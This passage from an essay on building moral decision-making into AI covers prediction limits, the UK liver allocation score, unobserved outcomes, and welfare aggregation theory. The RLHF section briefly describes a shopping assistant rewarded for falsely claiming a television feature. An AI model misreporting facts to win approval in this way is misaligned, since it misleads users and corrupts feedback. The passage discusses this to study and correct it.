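| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 billion billion |

Real agents have no oracle and must work out probabilities. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which arrows show which events affect the chances of others. Computing probabilities in an arbitrary network, whether exactly or approximately, is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings and plans over an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case, however long it runs.

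Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right, but the results concern the worst case, and machines may still do well in easier cases. If the events form a simple chain, for instance, the computation grows only in proportion to the chain's length. Some approximation methods are also fast if no probability in the network is close to zero. But the world may not meet these conditions, and many of the disasters a designer most wants to predict have probabilities close to zero.

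In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe the resulting trade-off between breadth and depth. *Breadth*, b, is the number of parties the system represents separately plus the number of links between them. *Depth*, H, is how many steps ahead it looks. They assume that a prediction requires αb + βbH^p units of resources, where α, β and p are constants and p is at least 1. If all three constants equal 1 and 120 units are available, a system with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead, one with a breadth of 20 can look 5 steps ahead, and one with a breadth of 40 can look only 2.

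Their worked example is a moderator on a small social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Welfare falls with polarisation and disagreement, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The scores depend on how far ahead the moderator looks:

| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
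|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, without foreseeing the backlash that makes this the worse option. Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. If the moderator groups the connector with the extremists, it has to treat all three alike, so it can't consider the better option however far ahead it looks. Kanwal and colleagues built the example to make this point, and they assume that the moderator knows exactly how the network behaves. A real moderator's model would also contain errors, and looking further ahead could compound them.

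### Horizons, discounting and sampling

Designers have several ways to make prediction affordable, and each one ignores or shrinks some of the consequences.

A *horizon* stops the prediction after a fixed number of steps. *Discounting* keeps later consequences but multiplies those t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an option brings a benefit of 40 now and a harm of 100 in ten steps. With a horizon of nine steps, the option scores 40. With γ = 0.9, the harm counts for about 35 and the option scores about 5. With γ = 0.99, the harm counts for about 90 and the option scores about −50.

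Uncertainty about later outcomes is a better reason to discount them than the delay itself, as with the welfare of future people. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, note that this uncertainty makes discounting difficult to avoid in practice. But if the system already multiplies each outcome by its probability, discounting for uncertainty as well counts it twice.

*Sampling* simulates a limited number of random futures and averages the results. This works well for common outcomes. But if an option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, 100 simulated futures will contain no disaster about 90% of the time. The option will then look safe, even if a risk-averse designer has given disasters extra weight.

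### A five-year horizon for liver transplants

In March 2018 the UK began to rank most adults waiting for a liver by a score that covers a fixed period into the future. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers were previously offered to centres by geographic zone, and each centre then chose among its patients by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant says on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page that the new system should increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

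NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's predicted survival over five years with a particular donor's liver minus their predicted survival over five years on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score cannot exceed five years, however long the patient would live after the transplant.

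Take two invented patients whose survival the system can predict exactly:

| | Dan, 30 | Eve, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Full gain | 32 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 4 years |

Eve gets the liver, even though Dan would gain almost three times as much from it. Any horizon shorter than 14 years gives the same result. Discounting at 3% a year would favor Dan instead, because he would gain about 19 discounted years and Eve about 9.

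Real patients show a similar pattern. Researchers applied the formula to patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, combining their records with some synthetic data. Younger and older patients were equally ill, with a median of 56 on the UK's standard severity scale, but their scores were far apart:

| Median, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
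| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a severity below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60.

The second row shows the effect of the five-year horizon. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so nearly everyone's predicted survival with a transplant is close to the maximum. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Yet the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would also consider survival after the transplant.

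A patient group warned in 2015 that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients stand to gain. The developers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, citing the BBC, reports that before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. The article gives the gap since the change as 156 days in one place and over 200 in another.

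*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, drew attention to a different problem, which affected patients with liver cancer. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the formula predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and so would gain less from a transplant. The error was hard to spot because the scheme used separate statistical models for the two groups, fitted to different sets of patients.

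The transplant service had already found that its formula gave patients with cancer too little priority. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* paper of November 2021 compares 14 versions of the formula in simulations based on 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. Patients with cancer made up 21% of the list and had received 12% of the livers. In the simulations, they ranked first for only 5% of livers under the existing formula and 15% under the version the service's working group recommended.

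By the paper's estimates, that version produced fewer patient-years than the existing formula (3,886 against 4,086), with almost the same number of deaths or removals from the list (48 against 49). The working group rejected the versions with the most patient-years because they gave too few livers to patients with cancer. The scheme was meant to maximise benefit, but the chosen version gave up about 5% of the estimated benefit to distribute livers more evenly between two groups of patients.

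The revision also favoured older patients. People in their sixties received 37% of the actual transplants but 43% in the recommended simulation. The NHS Blood and Transplant paper acknowledges this and attributes it to fairer treatment of patients with cancer, who tend to be older. That explains the extra shift but doesn't answer the objection to the five-year cap. The service kept the cap when it updated the formula on 4 October 2022, and again on 23 May 2023, when it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

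The best defence of the scheme is that it saves people who would otherwise die soon. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found it saves more lives than the old system, though they suspect that better estimates of need and national sharing explain this. The raw figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) finds that 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. The years under the scheme include the pandemic, which disrupted it, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

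Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting longer-term data, constraining the algorithm so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or removing age from the formula, which is the option they like least. Removing age would leave the five-year cap in place, so the formula would still give no weight to any years a 30-year-old gains after the first five.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

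Few data exist for predictions over a longer horizon. Most liver patients die, leave the list or have a transplant within two years of joining it, and after a transplant no one can observe how long the patient would have lived without one. The NHS Blood and Transplant paper found so few recorded deaths after two years that its working group preferred survival curves simulated from published research.

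Card and Smith describe the same gap in lending. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants and 54 repay. It knows that 90% of the people it approved repaid, but not how many of the 40 it refused would have. If its model underrates people with no credit history, the bank turns them down and never collects the evidence that would correct the model.

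This also limits tests of fairness. A regulator can check whether a bank approves the same share of older and younger applicants by looking at its decisions. To check whether it approves the same share of those in each group who *would have repaid*, the regulator needs to know whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. Card and Smith add that even tests based on outcomes usually cover only the applicants and only the immediate result, which amounts to setting γ to zero. A loan can pay for an education or lead to financial ruin, and either effect may take years to appear.

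Existing records can also mislead when past decisions shaped them. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have denied them the treatment that had kept their risk low.

The direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay. Card and Smith see the appeal but object that the bank would be learning at the expense of people who can't afford their loans. They also doubt that learning by trial and error suits most areas of policy, because it generally needs a stable environment, a short list of actions, a clear measure of success and a lot of data. The force of the first objection depends on the stakes. A better model might justify a few small loans to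 borderline applicants, but nobody should withhold liver transplants at random to improve predictions of survival.

### Training on simulated hindsight

A similar problem arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because people usually rate an answer as soon as they read it, before they have acted on it. If a shopping assistant wrongly says that a television has a feature the customer wants, the customer may rate the answer highly and discover the error only after the television arrives. The high rating then rewards the model for raising the customer's expectations.

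In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which Kaiqu Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model simulates what would happen if a customer followed an AI's advice, and an evaluator rates the advice after seeing that outcome. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, models trained this way served users' real goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. The method avoids waiting months for real consequences, but the evaluator sees only what the simulation includes. If the simulation of a television purchase ends at delivery, a fault that appears a year later has no effect on training.

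*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models how delayed harm could affect a whole community. One AI agent seeks its users' approval. The other scores the harm of each action over several periods, gives less weight to later periods and never takes an action it scores as worse than refusing. Users switch between the agents as they hear about each other's experiences. Under some conditions, nearly everyone adopts the second agent and the community doesn't switch back. Any harm that emerges only later is then locked in, even if the agent's values match the community's. This is a mathematical result about an idealised village, and real users might well abandon an agent once the harm became obvious.

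### Effects too distant to foresee

Some philosophers think the problem goes much deeper than missing data. In a 2000 paper, James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that such cases are common, because small changes in who meets whom, and when, alter which children are born, and those children go on to change other lives. The foreseeable effects of an ordinary act may therefore be a tiny part of its total effects. If the total determines what is right, he argued, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

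A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no reason to think either is more likely. If the unforeseeable effects have the same expected value under both options, the only difference is the life he saves. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely, partly because the resulting probabilities can depend on how one divides the possibilities up.

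In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves accepted the reply for cases like the bandit's but identified others where it fails. Giving money to prevent malaria saves children, which affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good in the long run and that it is bad. Because there is real evidence on both sides, nobody can simply assume that good and bad effects are equally likely. A liver scheme involves both kinds of ignorance. No one has any reason to think that Dan's descendants will do more harm than Eve's, so that possibility cancels out. But organ donation might fall if the public considers the scheme's rule unfair, or rise if the rule saves more lives, and the designers can't assume that these effects balance.

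Another reply is that a standard of right action need not be the method for choosing actions. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard rather than a strict decision procedure. A person can accept the standard and live by simpler rules, but a designer still has to predict the rules' effects to decide which ones to program.

Card and Smith answer more modestly that "we are not in a state of total ignorance", and that trying to help people generally does more good than trying to harm them. This justifies pulling someone back from a hole, but it offers much less guidance when both options are attempts to help, as when two patients need the same liver. Card and Smith would demand a high standard of justification for policies that impose a definite burden now for a possible benefit in the distant future.

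## Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Even perfect predictions of everyone's welfare wouldn't establish whether a point on Ana's scale is worth as much as a point on Chloe's. Suppose the clinic's software took its numbers from a questionnaire, and Chloe answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 while the others used 0 to 100. All of Chloe's numbers would be ten times too large. Or Chloe might have started counting at 100 instead of 0. The table shows the choice under each of three rules in both cases. The third rule, *Nash welfare*, multiplies everyone's welfare together.

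| Rule | Original numbers | Chloe's numbers × 10 | Chloe's numbers + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | North (160) | South (480) | North (260) |
| Maximin | South (40) | North (60) | North (60) |
| Nash welfare | Centre (90,000) | Centre (900,000) | North (594,000) |

Each rule relies on a different *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person's gain or level of welfare is larger than another's. The sum compares gains and losses. Adding 100 to Chloe's numbers raises all three totals equally, so the ranking stays the same, but scaling her numbers up makes her gains count for more. Maximin compares levels, so either change can stop Chloe from being the worst off. Nash welfare compares proportions. Moving the clinic from North to Centre triples Chloe's welfare and cuts Ana's by a third and Ben's by a sixth. Those proportions are the same in any unit, but they depend on what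 level of welfare counts as zero.

### What a welfare number can mean

At a minimum, welfare numbers show the order of a person's preferences. If Ana prefers North to Centre and Centre to South, the numbers 90, 60 and 40 represent that order, but so do 3, 2 and 1. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* cites a theorem by Gerard Debreu which guarantees that such numbers exist for any complete, consistent and continuous set of preferences. Infinitely many sets of numbers fit the same preferences, and the theorem gives no way to compare one person's numbers with another's.

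Choices between lotteries can give meaning to the differences between one person's numbers as well. Suppose Ana is indifferent between Centre for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of North and a 60% chance of South. If North is scored 1 and South 0, Centre must be 0.4. Economists call numbers built this way von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. On this scale, Ana's gain from South to Centre is two thirds as large as her gain from Centre to North, but her gains still can't be compared with Chloe's.

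### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings into one social ranking, and set five conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The social ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- The ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
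- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting breaks the second. Suppose Ana ranks the sites North, Centre, South, while Ben ranks them Centre, South, North and Chloe ranks them South, North, Centre. Then majorities prefer North to Centre, Centre to South, and South to North.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't solve the problem unless those strengths can be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, give a short proof of why. The independence condition lets a rule use only two numbers per person when it ranks North against Centre, and Ana's are 90 and 60. If her scale has no fixed unit or zero, those could just as well be 2 and 1, or 1,000 and 999. The size of the gap would mean something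 only relative to her score for a third option, which the rule has to ignore, so the rule can use only the fact that Ana prefers North.

Comparing welfare between people provides a way out of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had excluded such comparisons, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen (1999) explains in a Nobel lecture that comparing levels of welfare is enough, without any information about the size of gains. Maximin, for example, meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for welfare numbers.

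Economists test a rule by identifying the changes to the numbers that preserve their meaning, then checking that none of those changes affects the ranking. The table combines results from Blackorby and Bossert and from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In it, a and b are the same for everyone, aᵢ and bᵢ can differ between people, and the multipliers are positive.

| What the numbers convey | Changes that must not matter | Rules that pass |
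|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Any change that keeps each person's order | Always following one fixed person |
| Each person's order and differences | wᵢ becomes aᵢwᵢ + bᵢ | Always following one fixed person |
| Levels comparable between people | Any order-keeping change, the same for everyone | Maximin |
| Differences comparable between people | wᵢ becomes awᵢ + bᵢ | Utilitarian sum |
| Both comparable | wᵢ becomes awᵢ + b | Utilitarian sum, maximin |
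| Both comparable, with a true zero | wᵢ becomes awᵢ | Those two, Nash welfare and some prioritarian functions |

A *prioritarian function* gives a gain more weight when its recipient is worse off. One version adds up the square roots of people's welfare, which gives North 20.40 and Centre 20.29. If the designer subtracts 5 from everyone's welfare, North gets 18.87 and Centre 19.12, so the choice switches from North to Centre. A designer who wants this rule therefore has to know what level of welfare zero represents, even when the number of people is fixed.

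When both levels and differences of welfare can be compared between people, the sum and maximin are both possible, but few other rules are. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, a 2025 paper for control engineers, slightly overstates this when it concludes that the comparability assumption essentially determines the function. With three or more people and some further conditions, including equal treatment of everyone, the only possible rules are the sum, with some freedom in how to break ties, and *leximin*, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, draws the discouraging conclusion that even with both kinds of comparison, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

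### Putting everyone on one scale

The most common repair is to give each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then add. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. In the clinic case it picks North:

| Site | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Total if West is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
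| Centre | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 2.17 |
| South | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.11 |

The last column adds a fourth site, West, where Ana and Ben would each have a welfare of 0 and Chloe 10. West itself scores 0, but it becomes the worst option for Ana and Ben, so Centre rises from 0.40 to 0.67 on Ana's scale and from 0.50 to 0.83 on Ben's. Centre now beats North, although nobody's welfare at either site has changed.

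This breaks the independence condition, which Dhillon and Mertens deliberately weaken so that the strength of people's preferences can count. If a person's own preferences are the only evidence of that strength, it has to be judged by comparison with other options. In practice, this means that whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. A planner that generates its own options might change its choice because it added another bad option to the list.

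Scaling also removes differences in how much people have at stake. If the choice of site determines whether Chloe gets dialysis and whether Ben walks five minutes further, each of them has one point to gain or lose. But scaling prevents a person with very large scores from determining the outcome alone.

Sen objected in 1970 that other scales look just as fair, such as one that gives the worst option 0 and makes each person's numbers add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, argues in response that some scales are better than others at giving everyone an equal say. It favours scaling everyone's numbers to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The paper is mostly about how to weigh rival moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to people.

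Suppose Ben considers five of ten sites perfect and five useless, while Chloe considers one perfect, one useless and the other eight halfway between. On a 0-to-1 scale, Ben's scores for two sites differ by a full point in most pairs, while Chloe's are usually equal. Equalising the variance of their scores makes Chloe's about 2.2 times as large relative to Ben's.

Equal variance doesn't solve the problem with West, however. It picks North in the original clinic case but switches to Centre when West is added, just as 0-to-1 scaling does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method of this kind can also produce cyclic choices if it rescales the numbers for each decision. When there are only two sites, rescaling gives everyone the same amount at stake, so adding up the numbers is equivalent to a majority vote and the cycle from Arrow's theorem returns. They would instead set each person's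 scale once, using all the options that might ever come up, weighted by how likely they are. That removes the cycles, but they admit it would be much harder to use, because designers often have little idea where today's options fall in that range.

### Fixing the zero or the unit

Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, appeals to engineers because each person's utility can be measured in a different unit. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses it to train a model on feedback from several groups, so that a group can't dominate just because its utilities are on a larger scale. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) applies it to the *price of anarchy*, a measure of how much a system loses when everyone acts selfishly. In its example, rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy if welfare is a sum but not if it is a product.

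The designer then has to choose a zero for each person. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes bargaining rules that start from what each agent would get if negotiations failed. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), on traffic control, measures each agent's improvement over a fixed reference cost. Adding 100 to both Chloe's numbers and her reference point doesn't change the result, but the choice of reference point can. If Chloe's true zero is more than 15 points lower than the designer assumed, Nash welfare picks North instead of Centre.

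An alternative is to measure everyone's utility in a unit that doesn't depend on their preferences. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines people's utilities as comparable if some standard change to the world always raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Suppose each person's utility is x + v(y), where x is their hours of home care, y is everything else, and v varies between people. Then t extra hours of care add t to anyone's utility, so an hour of care can serve as the common unit.

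Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses such comparisons and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions must add up utilities. They also show that the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare can all be written as sums of comparable utilities, each in a different unit. Choosing between the three rules then means choosing a unit, and they accept that preferences alone may not settle that choice. They don't claim that their numbers measure how people feel. An hour of care might matter far more to Chloe than to Ana and still count as one unit on both of their scales.

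Quality-adjusted life years take a similar approach. They also resemble 0-to-1 scaling, except that the ends of the scale, death and full health, stay fixed whatever the options are. Adding a useless site therefore can't change how the others rank. But this approach requires assuming that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone.

### Fact, convention or value judgment

Economists turned against interpersonal comparisons partly because of Lionel Robbins, who argued in the 1930s that science can't establish them, so anyone who makes one is adding a value judgment. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks logical positivism, the philosophy behind his argument, did welfare economics great harm.

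John Harsanyi held that these comparisons are meaningful. He imagined people choosing between societies without knowing who they would be in them. To make such a choice, Ana must be able to judge whether being Chloe at South, with Chloe's tastes, is better than being Ben at North. Harsanyi assumed that everyone would make these judgments in the same way, but *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that many have disputed this assumption.

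Sen takes a position between these two. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even without an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs. Sen calls this partial comparability and argues that it is often enough for a decision. In the clinic case, suppose Ana and Ben share a scale and one of Chloe's points is worth m of theirs. North has the highest sum if m is below 2, Centre if it is between 2 and 3, and South if it is above 3. A designer who can rule out values of 2 or more therefore knows that North has the highest sum without knowing m exactly.

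I would not call the remaining uncertainty purely factual.

Sen points out that if comparisons of people's welfare are facts, better evidence should improve them, but if they are value judgments, people will disagree, and combining their opinions is another problem of social choice. A designer who uses unadjusted welfare scores is still making a judgment, because, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* observes, equal weights also express a view about distribution. The designer can at least publish the range of relative weights over which the system's choice stays the same.

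### People who exaggerate

If people report their own welfare scores, they may have reason to lie. Under the utilitarian sum, Chloe can move the clinic from North to South by multiplying all her scores by ten. Under maximin, Ana can move it from South to North by claiming a welfare of 5 at both Centre and South.

Scaling limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. With West on the list, Centre wins under 0-to-1 scaling, but Chloe prefers South. If she reports 20 for Centre instead of 30, Centre's total falls from 2.17 to 1.83 and South wins with 2.11. She can do the same under Nash welfare, where reporting 1 for Centre in the original three-site case moves the clinic from Centre to South.

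These examples reflect a general result that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, works for any rankings and can choose any of three or more options, then either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports a similar limit for scaling methods.

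It is less clear how much this matters in practice. To lie successfully, Chloe needs to know roughly what Ana and Ben will report, and under some voting rules the best lie can be computationally hard to find. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* argues that strategic voting is beneficial when judged by total utility. That argument concerns elections, where many people can vote strategically at once, so it gives little reason to expect a benefit when only one of three patients knows how the software works. Predicting welfare from records removes the need for a questionnaire, but people can still change their behaviour to look needier. The later discussion of learning from people's judgments covers training methods that reward honest reports.

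### People who have adapted to hardship

Honest answers can mislead too if people have adapted to hardship by feeling more satisfied or wanting less. Sen's examples include destitute people, exploited labourers and women in very unequal societies.

The effect on the score depends on how the numbers have changed. Suppose years of poor care lead Chloe to report 30 points more at every site, giving 40, 60 and 70. North still has the highest sum, but the maximin choice moves from South to Centre and the Nash welfare choice moves from Centre to North. Both changes leave Chloe worse off. If hardship had instead shrunk Chloe's original numbers to a quarter of their proper size, correcting them would move the highest sum from North to South, with a total of 240.

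Scaling from 0 to 1 cancels both distortions because it discards each person's starting point and unit, though in this case it picks North either way. It can't help if Chloe has stopped wanting the clinic nearby at all. It also rates someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a fairness objection, since satisfying the person who wants caviar costs far more.

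Sen proposes comparing what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy or take part in community life, and accepting that this will often give only a partial ranking. Under this approach, the designer would ask whether Chloe can get to a doctor, and her low expectations would not count against sending the clinic South.

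## Choosing a welfare function

Suppose the clinic's designer has settled all of this, so that a point of welfare means the same for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The numbers still don't pick a site, because each of the three wins under some widely used function:

| Function | Formula | North | Centre | South | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Σwᵢ | 160 | 140 | 120 | North |
| Isoelastic, with ρ = 2 | Σwᵢ^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) | −0.128 | −0.070 | −0.075 | Centre |
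| Nash welfare | w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ | 54,000 | 90,000 | 64,000 | Centre |
| Generalised Gini, with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | Σωᵢwᵢ↑ | 40 | 41.7 | 40 | Centre |
| Maximin | The lowest wᵢ | 10 | 30 | 40 | South |
| Leximin | Compare the lowest, then the next lowest, and so on | 10, 60, 90 | 30, 50, 60 | 40, 40, 40 | South |

The *isoelastic* function is the usual way to write a prioritarian function. Economists also name it after Anthony Atkinson, who used it to measure inequality. The number ρ sets how much priority the worse off get. At ρ = 0 the function is the utilitarian sum. At ρ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the sum of logarithms instead. A small gain to someone with welfare w counts in proportion to 1/w^ρ. At North, Ana has nine times Chloe's welfare, so a small gain to Chloe counts 3 times as much as the same gain to Ana if ρ is 0.5, 9 times if ρ is 1 and 81 times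 if ρ is 2.

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's welfare. It ranks options exactly as the isoelastic function does at ρ = 1, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

The *generalised Gini function* instead sorts people from worst off to best off (the arrow in the formula) and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that depends on their position. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, require the weights to be positive, to add up to 1 and to shrink at every step up the order. Weights that meet these conditions can still give different winners. North scores highest with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and South with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the score equals average welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, and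 Centre and South tie at 40.

Leximin breaks the earlier tie, in which a fourth person had a welfare of 5 at every site. It compares the next worst-off person at each site, who is Chloe at North and Centre, and selects South.

### One number that joins several functions

The *p-mean* puts the sum, Nash welfare and maximin on a single dial:

M_p = ((w₁^p + … + wₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the p-mean is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group of people the same way the sum does. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for n people is the nth root of Nash welfare. As p approaches minus infinity, it becomes the lowest welfare level. For positive welfare, a p-mean gives the same ranking as the isoelastic function with ρ = 1 − p. Values of p above 1 favour people who are already well off, and *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey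 and Chowdhury, 2026) treats p ≤ 1 as the range of interest for fairness.

| p | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 40 |
| 0 | 37.8 | 44.8 | 40 |
| −1 | 23.5 | 42.9 | 40 |
| −2 | 17.0 | 41.0 | 40 |
| −4 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 40 |
| Minus infinity | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The welfare function ranks North first when p is above about 0.47, Centre first when p is between about −2.54 and 0.47, and South first when p is lower still. A designer who is sure that p should be between −2 and 0 can therefore send the clinic to Centre without settling the exact value, but one who is undecided between 0.4 and 0.5 has to settle it, because those two values lead to different sites.

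### Conditions that tell the functions apart

Economists often argue about general conditions instead of formulas. Four of them separate most of these functions:

- *Pareto*: if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, the score rises.
- *Anonymity*: swapping two people's welfare levels leaves the score unchanged.
- *The transfer principle*, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton: moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.
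- *Separability*: people who fare the same under two options don't affect which of the two ranks higher.

| | Pareto | Anonymity | Transfers | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Yes | Indifferent | Yes |
| Isoelastic (ρ above 0) and Nash, for positive welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | In part | Yes | In part | No |
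| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximin scores an outcome by the welfare of its worst-off person, so a Pareto improvement, which helps someone and harms no one, is guaranteed to raise the score only if everyone gains. If Ana's welfare rises from 40 to 90 and Ben's from 40 to 60 while Chloe's stays at 40, the score stays at 40.

The Gini function's failure is less obvious. Suppose one option gives Ana 50 and Ben 20, another gives Ana 36 and Ben 28, and Chloe's welfare is the same under both. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from worst off to best off, the second option scores higher if Chloe is at 10 (20.3 to 20), but the first scores higher if she is at 90 (41.7 to 41). Her level changes Ana's and Ben's positions in the order, which changes how much their gains and losses count.

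Whether that is a fault depends on how we understand inequality. If a person's standing relative to others matters in itself, Chloe's level is relevant. But a planner that rejects separability can't safely leave anybody out of the calculation, even people on other continents whom the decision doesn't affect. It would therefore have to predict everyone's welfare, which is difficult.

The Gini function gives up separability but, unlike a prioritarian function, doesn't need a true zero. Adding 5 to everyone's welfare adds 5 to every score and doesn't change their order. The earlier result that little besides the sum and leximin survives without a true zero doesn't rule out the Gini function, because that result assumes separability. So a designer who wants priority for the worse off but doesn't trust the zero on a life-satisfaction survey has a reason to prefer Gini weights.

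Leximin passes all four tests but fails a fifth, continuity. It ranks a gain of a thousandth of a point to the worst-off person above any gain to everyone else, but if that small gain shrinks to zero, the ranking suddenly reverses. No formula can give every possible welfare vector a single score that preserves leximin's ranking, so a program has to compare the sorted lists directly.

Only p-means with p below 1 satisfy the four conditions if we also require continuity and require that the ranking stay the same when everyone's unit of welfare changes by the same factor. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) cites a result of this kind as a reason to work with p-means, though the result doesn't determine which p to use.

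### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Bentham told his readers to add up pleasures and pains but never explained why they should add. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied an argument. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population, with three conditions on how to rank lotteries over outcomes:

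1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall follows expected utility theory.
2. So does the ranking by how good they are for each person.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

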